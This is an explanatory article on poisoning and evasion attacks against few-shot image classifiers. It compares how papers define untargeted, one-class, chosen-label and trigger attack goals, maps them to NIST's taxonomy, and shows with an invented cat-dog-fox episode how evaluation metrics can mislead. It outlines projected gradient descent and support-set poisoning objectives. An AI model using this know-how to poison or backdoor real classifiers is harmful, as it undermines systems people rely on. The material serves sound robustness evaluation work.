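# Targeted versus untargeted attacks on few-shot learning classifiers

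## How few-shot classifiers learn a task, and where an attacker can interfere

Few-shot classification sorts inputs, usually images, into classes with only a handful of labelled examples each. The classifier gains general knowledge from earlier training on other data, then learns the new classes from those few examples. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) lists medical diagnosis, biometric security and autonomous driving among its uses. Because the classifier learns each class from so few examples, an attacker who tampers with one can substantially change what it learns. Untargeted attacks aim to lower accuracy over all classes, while targeted attacks aim at one class, one input, or inputs that carry a specific pattern.

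### The episode

Researchers usually test few-shot classifiers on episodes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced this format. An episode is a small task with a support set, the labelled examples from which the classifier learns, and a query set, the inputs it must then label. An N-way K-shot episode has N classes with K labelled examples each, so a 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images.

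*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in 100 classes, 20 of which are kept for testing. Each 5-way test episode draws five of those 20 unseen classes at random, then five support images and 15 different query images from each class, for a total of 75 queries. The classifier adapts to the support set and labels the queries, and its score is the share it gets right.

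Random guessing in a five-way task gets 20% of queries right, or 1/N with N classes. An attack that lowers accuracy to 20% has removed everything the learner gained from the support set. Accuracy well below 20% means the learner is systematically wrong.

A single episode gives a poor estimate of a classifier's accuracy. Snell and colleagues reported 68.20% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, with a 95% interval of ±0.66 points over 600 episodes. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between episodes. Testing on only 75 queries per episode would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The rest of the variation comes from which classes and photographs are drawn, since some sets of five classes look alike and some sets of five photographs represent their class badly. A 5-point drop on one attacked episode could therefore be chance. This is why evaluators average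 over hundreds of episodes, and the comparison is more precise if the clean and attacked runs use the same episodes.

### Four ways from support set to prediction

Prototypical networks, the design of Snell and colleagues, are the simplest to follow. An encoder, which is a neural network $f$, turns each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Training has arranged these vectors so that images of one class lie close together. For each class $k$ the method averages the feature vectors of that class's support examples $S_k$ into a prototype:

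$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The classifier gives each query the label of the nearest prototype. The encoder stays the same from one episode to the next, so the support set affects predictions only through the five averages that serve as prototypes. With squared Euclidean distance, the boundary between two classes is the flat surface halfway between their prototypes. Altering a cat image in the support set moves only the cat prototype, but this shifts the boundary between cats and each of the other four classes.

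MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapts the network's own weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, trained a set of starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent suffice for a new task:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the predictions on the support set get worse. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. All classes share the weights, so an altered dog image can change how the adapted network handles cats. Finn and colleagues say their training makes the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the weights, so that small updates bring large improvements. Small malicious updates might likewise do large harm, but that is a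 guess until someone measures it.

Another family of few-shot classifiers takes the whole support set as input and adapts to the task without a gradient step. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) presents SNAIL, which treats a 5-way 5-shot episode as a sequence of 25 image-label pairs in random order, followed by the query image, whose label the network predicts. The network uses the support examples directly instead of learning task-specific weights from them.

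*Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) describes CNAPs, in which a second network computes some of the classifier's parameters from the support set in one forward pass. This network computes the final layer's weights class by class, along with parameters that rescale and shift the encoder's activations. The scaling and shifting parameters make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters, but they depend on the whole support set, so one altered image can change the features of every class.

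These designs are now mostly historical. Most work from 2025 and 2026 starts from a foundation model, a large encoder that someone else has trained on a vast collection of images, and freezes it. Common choices are CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The user computes feature vectors for the support images and fits a small classifier on top. This classifier can be a set of prototypes, as in 2017, or a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the feature vectors and their labels. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) describes a general shift from training representations to reusing them.

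Models that learned from captions can also use class names. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, survey ways to do this: CoOp learns the wording of the text prompt, CLIP-Adapter adds small trainable layers, and Tip-Adapter and LP++ blend image scores with text scores. These additions may matter less than the encoder. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, fitted a plain logistic regression to the frozen features of PE-Core-L, a newer CLIP-type encoder, and counted each class name as an additional training example. They reached 87.1% with one image per class and 91.4% with 16, averaged over 11 datasets, and found that more elaborate adapters did not materially improve results on the same features.

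Those percentages are not comparable with the 68.20% of Snell and colleagues, because the 11-dataset benchmark does not use 5-way episodes. The classifier must choose among all the classes of a dataset, so chance accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is 0.1%. Results are averaged over three random draws of support images. Security researchers still use episodes even with the new encoders. Lai and colleagues, for instance, test CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks. Much of the attack evidence is older than the encoders. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked MAML, SNAIL and prototypical networks in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, and Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) concentrated on a successor of CNAPs in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*.

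### Altering a query or altering the support set

An attacker can alter an input that the classifier must label after it has learned its task, which is called evasion, or alter the examples from which it learns, which is called poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two by timing, with poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. That distinction is less clear for a few-shot classifier, because every new task brings its own small training stage long after the main training has ended. Oldewage and colleagues therefore restate the distinction as query attacks (evasion) and support attacks (poisoning), and they stress that in a support attack the learner's main training was clean.

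Altering a query affects only the prediction for that query, but altering the support set can make the classifier mislabel inputs the attacker has never seen. The supplier of a pretrained model can also tamper with the model itself, which NIST classifies as model poisoning.

To poison the support set, an attacker must get images into it. Wang and colleagues consider a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet, where anyone may have planted them. The planted images can be correctly labeled and altered too slightly to see, so checking them by eye does not help. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to plant images when the examples are few and come from a trusted source.

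Each example has a large influence because the support set is small. In a support set of 25 images, with five per class, one image is 4% of the set and 20% of its class. In a training set of a million images, it is 0.0001% of the set. Suppose a classifier uses prototypes and each image's feature is a single number. All five cat images sit at 0 and the dog prototype sits at 10, so the boundary is at 5. If an attacker moves one cat image to −10, the cat prototype drops to −2 and the boundary to 4, and every cat query between 4 and 5 is now labeled "dog". With 1,000 images per class, as in a million-image set with 1,000 classes, the same change would move the boundary only from 5 to 4.995.

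Class names reduce the effect of an altered image. In the model of Bensaid and colleagues, a name counts as κ extra images, and they put κ at 4 to 8 for CLIP-type encoders. With κ = 4 and the name also at 0, the altered cat image makes up one ninth of the class average instead of one fifth, and the boundary moves only to about 4.4. An attacker who can alter images but not names therefore has less influence on a classifier that uses both. In the other designs, the influence of one image is harder to calculate. For example, SNAIL's attention mechanism can put most of its weight on a single support example.

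### How an attack finds its changes

Most image attacks work under a limit, written ε (epsilon), on how much any pixel value may change. The size of the change that ε allows depends on the pixel scale. An ε of 0.05 allows a shift of about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Oldewage and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiment. In others they used values up to 0.3, which they call mostly imperceptible, and 1.0, which anyone looking at the images would notice. For poisoning, the attacker's budget includes ε and also limits how many support examples the attacker may alter and in which classes. Some threat models don't use ε. Wang and colleagues, for example, let the attacker replace a limited number of examples with anything.

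Within the limit, the usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test. It runs as follows:

1. Add a small random change, within ε, to the original image.
2. Work out for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the classifier's loss, and move the pixel a fixed small step that way.
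3. Pull any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

An evasion attack alters a query image, using the loss on that query. A poisoning attack alters support images, and each round is longer. The learner adapts to the current altered support set and labels some queries that the attacker holds, and the attacker traces the loss on those queries back through the adaptation to the support pixels. Oldewage and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a step of 0.0015, so a pixel could move 0.15 in total, enough to cross the whole range of permitted changes from −0.05 to +0.05. An attack whose steps add up to less than ε may look weak only because it stopped early.

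PGD can also miss a damaging change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better. They could not rule out isolated changes that raise the loss further, and they tested only changes to the inputs of a fixed classifier. When the loss depends on an adaptation step, the final losses may not cluster as tightly. A small accuracy drop under PGD can therefore mean either that the learner is robust or that the search failed to find a more damaging change.

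Step 2 requires gradients, so the attacker must know the model in detail. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. For few-shot learners, Xu and colleagues specify that a white-box attacker also knows the adaptation process. A black-box attacker can still run PGD on a substitute model and hope the altered images also fool the real one.

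White-box tests measure the worst case, so evaluators run them even where no real attacker would know so much. When a few-shot system uses a frozen public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, anyone can download the encoder's weights, while the support set and the small classifier on top may stay private. NIST calls this partial knowledge gray-box. Evaluators of such a system have to state separately whether the attacker knew the encoder, the support images and the method that fits the final classifier.

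## Stating the attacker's goal: every class, one class or one input

An evaluator also has to state what the attacker wants. Calling an attack "targeted" is not enough, because researchers use the word in at least four senses: attacks on one class, attacks on one input, attacks on inputs that carry a pattern, and attacks that must produce a particular wrong label.

In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the classes might be cat, dog, fox, owl and hare, with 15 queries per class. An untargeted attacker wants wrong labels on as many of the 75 queries as possible. A one-class attacker who has picked cats wants the 15 cat queries to get any label other than "cat". A single-query attacker wants any wrong label on one particular cat photograph. A chosen-label attacker wants that photograph to be labelled "dog", so the attack fails if the label is "fox". A trigger attacker wants every photograph with a particular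 mark, such as a small yellow square in the corner, to be labelled "dog", whatever animal it shows, and wants photographs without the mark to get their usual labels.

The same result can therefore be a success or a failure, depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attack leaves 13 of the 15 cat queries with wrong labels, 11 of them "fox" and two "dog", and doesn't change the labels of the other 60 queries. The attack has nearly succeeded if the goal was to have cats misclassified, but mostly failed if the goal was to have them labeled "dog". If the goal was to ruin the whole classifier, the attack has left four of its five classes unaffected.

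### Which inputs, and which wrong label

These goals involve two separate choices, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call attack specificity and error specificity in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. Attack specificity is about which inputs are misclassified. An attack is sample-specific if the attacker has picked out certain inputs and sample-generic if any input may be misclassified. Error specificity is about which wrong label they receive. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants one particular label and error-generic if any wrong label will do.

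"Targeted" can refer to either choice, and Xu and colleagues use it for both in one paper. In their review of earlier attacks, a targeted attacker wants the classifier to give an altered test input a specific label. In their own threat model, a targeted attacker wants to lower performance on a chosen subset of test inputs, and it doesn't matter which wrong labels those inputs get.

The double meaning probably comes from the difference between evasion and poisoning. An evasion attacker alters the input itself, so the only remaining choice is the wrong label. A poisoning attacker must first decide which queries should fail. In one example that Xu and colleagues cite, Koh and Liang flipped an image classifier's prediction on one chosen test image in 57% of attempts by altering a single random training image.

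A targeted attack has a stricter goal than an untargeted one because it must produce a particular wrong label. Every attack that gets a cat photograph labeled "dog" also gets it mislabeled, but an attack can get it mislabeled without producing "dog". So on the same altered data, the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate. A lower targeted rate is not evidence that the classifier is more robust.

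### The two objectives of Xu and colleagues

Let $S$ be the clean support set, $S'$ the attacker's altered version of it, and $F_{S'}$ the classifier that the learner builds from $S'$. The untargeted attacker, whose attack Xu and colleagues also call denial-of-service, solves

$$\max_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[L(F_{S'}(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of test inputs $x$ and true labels $y$ for the task, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The one-class attacker, whose target is class $t$, solves

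$$\max_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T,\ y=t}\big[L(F_{S'}(x),\,y)\big]$$

The attacker averages the loss over inputs from all five classes in the untargeted case and over cats alone in the one-class case. The two objectives are otherwise the same. If every class supplies the same number of queries, the untargeted objective is the mean of the five class losses, and the one-class objective is the loss for cats.

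The one-class objective places no constraint on the other classes, so an attack that ruined accuracy on all five classes would satisfy it as fully as one that ruined accuracy only on cats.

Neither objective measures the number of mistakes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a query's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. With five classes, lowering $p$ from 0.6 to 0.15 adds about 1.4 to the loss and must cause a mistake, because some other class now has a higher probability. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 4.6, but the classifier already had that query wrong. An attacker who maximises loss can therefore waste effort on queries that are already misclassified, and this may be part of the reason when accuracy drops only modestly.

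### Scoring the attack without test data

Both averages run over test inputs, which a real attacker would not have. Xu and colleagues therefore use the clean support examples as a substitute:

$$\max_{S'}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S} L(F_{S'}(x),\,y)$$

In each round the learner adapts to the altered photographs, and the attacker scores the resulting classifier on the original photographs with their true labels. For a one-class attack, the sum includes only the original photographs of class $t$. In the example, the untargeted attacker scores the classifier on 25 photographs and the one-class attacker on five. The attack works only if the errors on those few photographs carry over to new ones.

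The substitute is probably least accurate when the budget is small. If the attacker alters one photograph out of 25, the other 24 are used both to adapt the learner and to score the result. The learner has just fitted those 24, so their loss is likely to be lower than the loss on new queries. An attacker who holds some labelled queries avoids this problem, so an evaluator has to report the choice of scoring data as part of the attack setting.

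Attacks with the same target class can differ in which support examples the attacker may alter. Xu and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which alters examples of the target class, from an influence attack, which alters only examples of another class. If the target class is cats, an influence attacker might alter only dog photographs.

### Ruining a class whatever appears beside it

In the objectives above, the episode is fixed: the attacker knows that cats will appear with dogs, foxes, owls and hares. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, set a harder goal. Their attacker prepares a set of altered cat photographs that should make the classifier fail on cats whichever other classes the user puts in the episode. In simplified form, the attacker solves

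$$\max_{S'_t}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{other classes}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x:\,y=t}\big[L(F_{S'_t\,\cup\,S_{-t}}(x),\,t)\big]$$

where $S'_t$ is the altered support set for class $t$ and $S_{-t}$ holds the support examples of the other classes. In every round of the search, Tan and colleagues draw new companion classes, new support and query images for them, and new queries of class $t$. Only the photographs under attack carry over from round to round, and the attacker may alter all of them. With a pool of 20 classes, such as the test classes of miniImageNet, a target class has 3,876 possible sets of four companions.

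A one-dimensional prototype classifier shows why this is harder. Suppose cat queries are at 0, the fox prototype is at 4 and the other prototypes are further away. Moving the cat prototype to −5 causes cat queries to be classified as foxes, because they are now 5 away from "cat" and only 4 away from "fox". If the user then builds an episode whose nearest companion class is at 30, the same altered cat examples do no harm. An attacker who does not know the companion classes has to move the prototype much further, or in a direction that works against most of them.

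Choosing a specific wrong label doesn't suit this goal well, because "dog" may not be among the labels in the next episode. Tan and colleagues require only that most queries of class $t$ get some wrong label. They also require that the altered photographs still look like cats and that the classifier still group them together, while placing unaltered photographs of cats outside that group.

The paper's notation mixes two senses of "targeted". In the threat model, $t$ is the class the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. One of the paper's two attacks is a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that produces a chosen prediction, and in its formula $t$ is that prediction. If $t$ meant "cat" in both places, the formula would describe an attack that makes cats easier to recognise.

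### The class that loses queries and the class that receives them

When a classifier mislabels a cat query, it assigns the query to another class. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, call the class that loses its queries the victim class and the class that receives other classes' queries the supplanter class. They worked with ordinary image classifiers, starting from pretrained weights and retraining the whole network on poisoned data, but the distinction applies equally to a few-shot episode.

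In one of Zhao and Lao's attacks, the attacker picks a supplanter class and wants the network to assign every input to it. The attacker takes an image from another class, strengthens the features of its true class, weakens any features of the supplanter class, and labels it as the supplanter. Zhao and Lao hypothesised that training on such an image would expand the range of inputs assigned to the supplanter as far as possible. They retrained a ResNet-50 network on a single poisoned image, and within 20 epochs its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%. The share of images from other classes that it assigned to the supplanter rose by 85.60 percentage points. Few users would retrain on only one image, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary retraining.

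In the example episode, if the attack succeeded with "dog" as the supplanter, the classifier would label all 75 queries "dog". Fifteen of those labels would be right, so accuracy would be 20%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy alone would not show whether the classifier had learned nothing or the attacker had steered it.

Zhao and Lao's other attack aims to make the classifier fail on one victim class without lowering accuracy on the rest. They consider this fundamentally harder because poisoned data from one class also shifts predictions for the others. Their attacker therefore supplies mislabeled images from the victim class and correctly labeled images with strengthened features from every other class. This goal is stricter than Xu and colleagues' one-class objective, which doesn't require accuracy on the other classes to be preserved.

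Zhao and Lao call the attack with a supplanter "error-generic" and the attack on a victim class "error-specific". Under Cinà and colleagues' definitions, these names would be swapped. The supplanter attack would be error-specific because it requires one particular wrong label, and the victim attack would be error-generic because any wrong label meets its goal.

### Harm inside and outside the target

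Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a definition that covers most of these cases. Their attacker picks a group $G$ of similar inputs and wants the classifier to fail on that group and nowhere else. In the notation used above, the damage to the group is the rise in its error rate:

$$D(G)=\Pr\big[F_{S'}(x)\neq y \mid x\in G\big]-\Pr\big[F_{S}(x)\neq y \mid x\in G\big]$$

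They call this the target damage, and the same quantity for inputs outside $G$ the collateral damage. A good attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. If the classifier got three of the 15 cats wrong before the attack and 13 afterwards, with no change for the other animals, the target damage is 67 percentage points and the collateral damage is zero.

The choice of $G$ determines the attacker's goal. If $G$ contains every input, the attack is untargeted and there are no other inputs to spare. If $G$ contains all cats, the attack targets one class and spares the others. If $G$ is a single photograph, it is a single-query attack. Jagielski and colleagues measured damage on test inputs that the attacker had never seen, so an attack had to work on the group as a whole. By adding 126 poisoned images, they reached an error rate of 74% on one group in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures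 in ten classes, while accuracy on other inputs stayed close to the clean model's.

They call their attack "class-untargeted" because any wrong label counts as success, even though the attack aims at a chosen group. An evaluator who reads only that phrase could easily mistake it for an attack on overall accuracy.

Jagielski and colleagues describe the target of a trigger attack as all the data with the trigger pattern added, while the same data without the pattern must keep its usual labels. In the few-shot setting, *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) considers an attacker who plants the pattern in the support set the user fine-tunes on, and applies six well-known backdoor methods to 5-way 5-shot tasks.

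The table gives the formula for each goal under poisoning. In it, $x_0$ is the chosen photograph, $y_0$ its true label, $y_a$ the attacker's label, and $\tau(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added. An evasion attacker would search over changes to the query instead of over $S'$.

| Goal | Objective | Success in the example episode | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $\max_{S'} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(F_{S'}(x), y)$ | Wrong labels across all 75 queries | Xu and colleagues |
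| One-class | The same, over inputs with $y=t$ only | Wrong labels on the 15 cat queries; the other 60 do not count | Xu and colleagues |
| One-class, any companions | The one-class objective, averaged over the other classes | Cat queries fail beside any four other classes | Tan and colleagues |
| One-class, others spared | High target damage, low collateral damage | Cat queries fail and the other 60 do as well as before | Zhao and Lao |
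| One supplanter class | The untargeted objective, with poisoned images labeled as the supplanter | All 75 queries come out as "dog" | Zhao and Lao |
| Single-query | $\max_{S'} L(F_{S'}(x_0), y_0)$ | One cat photograph gets any wrong label | Koh and Liang |
| Chosen-label | $\min_{S'} L(F_{S'}(x_0), y_a)$ | That photograph comes out as "dog" | Xu and colleagues, in their review of earlier attacks |
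| Trigger | $\min_{S'} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[L(F_{S'}(\tau(x)), y_a) + L(F_{S'}(x), y)]$ | Photographs with the yellow square come out as "dog"; the rest get their usual labels | *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* |

### Where one-class attacks fall in NIST's taxonomy

In March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the current edition of NIST's official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025). Their classification of poisoning draws on the framework of Cinà and colleagues. Before citing the edition's attack codes, it is worth checking NIST's page for it, where the agency has flagged an error on the first page of the code index.

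Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks first by the kind of harm they do. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which stops people from getting useful service from the system. Integrity attacks make the system produce the predictions that the attacker wants. They include targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which makes the model react to a trigger. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the test inputs.

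Untargeted, single-query and trigger attacks on a support set fit these categories directly, but a one-class attack does not. It is narrower than an indiscriminate attack, because it aims at cats and not at owls, but broader than an attack on a few chosen inputs, because it covers every cat photograph that a user may submit later. The closest match is the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which Vassilev and colleagues discuss under targeted poisoning, although they note that it generalises to the whole group. By that precedent, a one-class attack counts as targeted poisoning and as an integrity violation.

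Researchers have not settled on one classification. Tan, Chong and colleagues call their one-class attack an integrity attack in their extended paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021). Zhao and Lao present both of their attacks as class-level availability attacks, but concede that the attack on a victim class can count as an extension of targeted poisoning. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on one known input as extremes, with subpopulation attacks as a more realistic goal. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also places subpopulation attacks between the two, because they target a distribution of inputs rather than isolated points.

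The category affects what a reader expects of a defence. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects availability poisoning, because the model gets so much worse, but that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A one-class attack can resemble either, depending on the number of classes. If classes are equally sized, it affects half of all queries in a two-way episode, a fifth in a five-way episode, and one in a thousand on ImageNet.

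## Choosing measures, and why mean accuracy can mislead

Most few-shot papers report mean accuracy, the share of all queries classified correctly, averaged over episodes. This measure suits an untargeted attack. After an attack on one class, however, mean accuracy can fall much less than the target class's accuracy, or more than the damage to that class alone could explain.

### How far one class can move the mean

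The recall of class $k$, written $r_k$, is the share of its queries that the classifier labels correctly. If every class has the same number of queries, mean accuracy is the average of the $N$ recalls:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

Suppose an attack lowers the recall of the target class from $r_t$ to zero, and the recall of each other class changes by $\Delta_k$. Mean accuracy then falls by

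$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}=\frac{r_t}{N}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\neq t}\Delta_k$$

If the classifier recognised 80% of cats before the attack and none after it, that loss alone lowers mean accuracy by 16 points in a five-way episode and 4 points in a 20-way episode. The spillover is the total change from the other classes, which can be positive or negative. Those classes gain accuracy when the attack stops their queries from being misclassified as the target class, and lose accuracy when it moves the target class into their decision regions.

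*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) gives figures that let us calculate the spillover. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. When 40% of participants maliciously relabelled their dog pictures as cats, recall on dogs in CIFAR-10 fell by 69.2 points, to zero. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so this alone should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, but accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall between them. Cats probably gained most, because the unpoisoned model often confused the two animals and labelled 200 of the 1,000 test dogs "cat".

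### One episode, three attacks

The invented episode with cats, dogs, foxes, owls and hares shows spillover in both directions. In the tables, each row is a true class and each column a label that the classifier assigns. Before any attack, the classifier gets 60 of the 75 queries right:

| Clean | cat | dog | fox | owl | hare | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
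| **dog** | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 73.3% |
| **fox** | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 66.7% |
| **owl** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 93.3% |
| **hare** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 86.7% |

A one-class attacker alters the cat photographs in the support set and moves the cat prototype far away from every animal:

| One-class attack | cat | dog | fox | owl | hare | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 13.3% |
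| **dog** | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 86.7% |
| **fox** | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 86.7% |
| **owl** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 93.3% |
| **hare** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |

The classifier now gets ten more cats wrong, which by itself would lower mean accuracy by 13.3 points. But the clean classifier had mislabelled two dogs, three foxes and a hare as cats. The cat prototype is no longer near them, so the attacked classifier labels all six correctly, and mean accuracy falls by only 5.3 points, to 74.7%.

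If the cat prototype had landed among the owls instead, the classifier would have labelled some owl queries "cat". Suppose the cat, dog and fox rows are as in the table above, but the classifier also labels nine owls and three hares "cat", leaving five owls and 11 hares correct. Recall on cats is again 13.3%, but mean accuracy is now 58.7%.

An untargeted attack can reach the same mean accuracy by spreading the errors over all five classes:

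| Untargeted attack | cat | dog | fox | owl | hare | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 60.0% |
| **dog** | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 53.3% |
| **fox** | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 46.7% |
| **owl** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 66.7% |
| **hare** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 66.7% |

### The measures and the goals they suit

Evaluators mostly choose among six measures. In the formulas, $a$ is the accuracy or recall that the evaluator compares before and after the attack.

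| Measure | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k$ | Untargeted attacks |
| Target-class recall | $r_t$ | One-class attacks |
| Accuracy on the other classes | $\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq t} r_k$ | One-class attacks that must spare the rest |
| Worst-class recall | $\min_k r_k$ | Attacks whose target the evaluator does not know, and uneven untargeted attacks |
| Attack success rate | attempts that meet the goal ÷ all attempts | Single-query, chosen-label and trigger attacks |
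| Relative drop | $100\times(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{attacked}})/a_{\text{clean}}$ | Comparing learners with different clean accuracy |

Certified accuracy is a different kind of measure, because it counts only the queries whose correct label provably survives every attack within a budget.

Applied to the invented episode, the measures give very different pictures of the same attack:

| | Clean | One-class, cats moved away | One-class, cats moved among owls | Untargeted |
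|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80.0% | 74.7% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Cat recall | 80.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 80.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| Worst-class recall | 66.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| Success rate: cats with any wrong label | 20.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| Relative drop in mean accuracy | – | 6.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Relative drop in cat recall | – | 83.3% | 83.3% | 25.0% |

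The attack that moves cats away lowers mean accuracy by 6.7% and cat recall by 83.3%. Someone could call the classifier robust by reporting only the first figure, or broken by reporting only the second. Mean accuracy can be calculated from target-class recall and accuracy on the other classes, so a paper that reports those two gives readers all three. By Jagielski and colleagues' definition, this attack's collateral damage is −10 points, because accuracy on the other classes rose.

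Worst-class recall helps when nobody knows which class the attacker chose. It also shows whether an untargeted attack has hit some classes harder than others. *GF-Score* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues on networks trained to resist altered inputs, whose accuracy on such inputs varied by over 30 points between classes. Because of such gaps, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) aims to improve worst-class accuracy. In a few-shot episode, however, the lowest recall depends partly on chance. If a classifier had a true recall of 80% on all five classes, the lowest of the five recalls measured on 15 queries each would still average about 68%. The evaluator therefore has to compare worst-class recall under attack with clean worst-class recall, not clean mean accuracy.

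Relative drop corrects for different starting points. Oldewage and colleagues use it because the model on which they prepare an attack and the model they attack may differ in clean accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits and from 35.2% to 12.3% on traffic signs. These drops are nearly equal in percentage points (21.4 and 22.9), but the relative drops are 24% and 65%. Relative drop does not correct for chance accuracy. In a five-way episode, where chance is 20%, falling to chance is a relative drop of 75% for a learner that starts at 80%, but 50% for one that starts at 40%. Papers that report relative drops should also report the accuracies, as Oldewage and colleagues do in their appendix.

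### What counts as a success

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Tan and colleagues divide the number of mislabeled target-class queries by the total number of target-class queries, so their rate is one minus the recall and includes mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack. Their learners had clean accuracies between 72.7% and 89.0%, so for a class of average difficulty this success rate would be roughly 11% to 27% with no attack.

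The usual remedy is to count only queries that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. In the invented episode, the clean classifier labelled 12 cats correctly. If the two cats still labelled correctly after the one-class attack are among those 12, the attack broke ten of 12, or 83.3%, instead of 86.7%. The correction matters more for weaker attacks. For the untargeted attack, the rate on cats falls from 40% to 25%, again assuming that the cats still labelled correctly were also correct before. But this rate ignores queries that the attack fixes. Moving the cats away broke ten of the 60 queries that had been correct, or 16.7%, but mean accuracy fell by only 5.3 points because the attack also fixed other queries.

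A chosen-label attack has a similar baseline problem. If the attacker wants cats labelled "fox", 11 of 15 cats end up with that label, but the clean classifier had already labelled two of those 11 "fox". Excluding those two leaves nine successes in 13 attempts, or 69%. For the dogs in Tolpegin and colleagues' study, 20% of attempts would count as successes before any poisoning.

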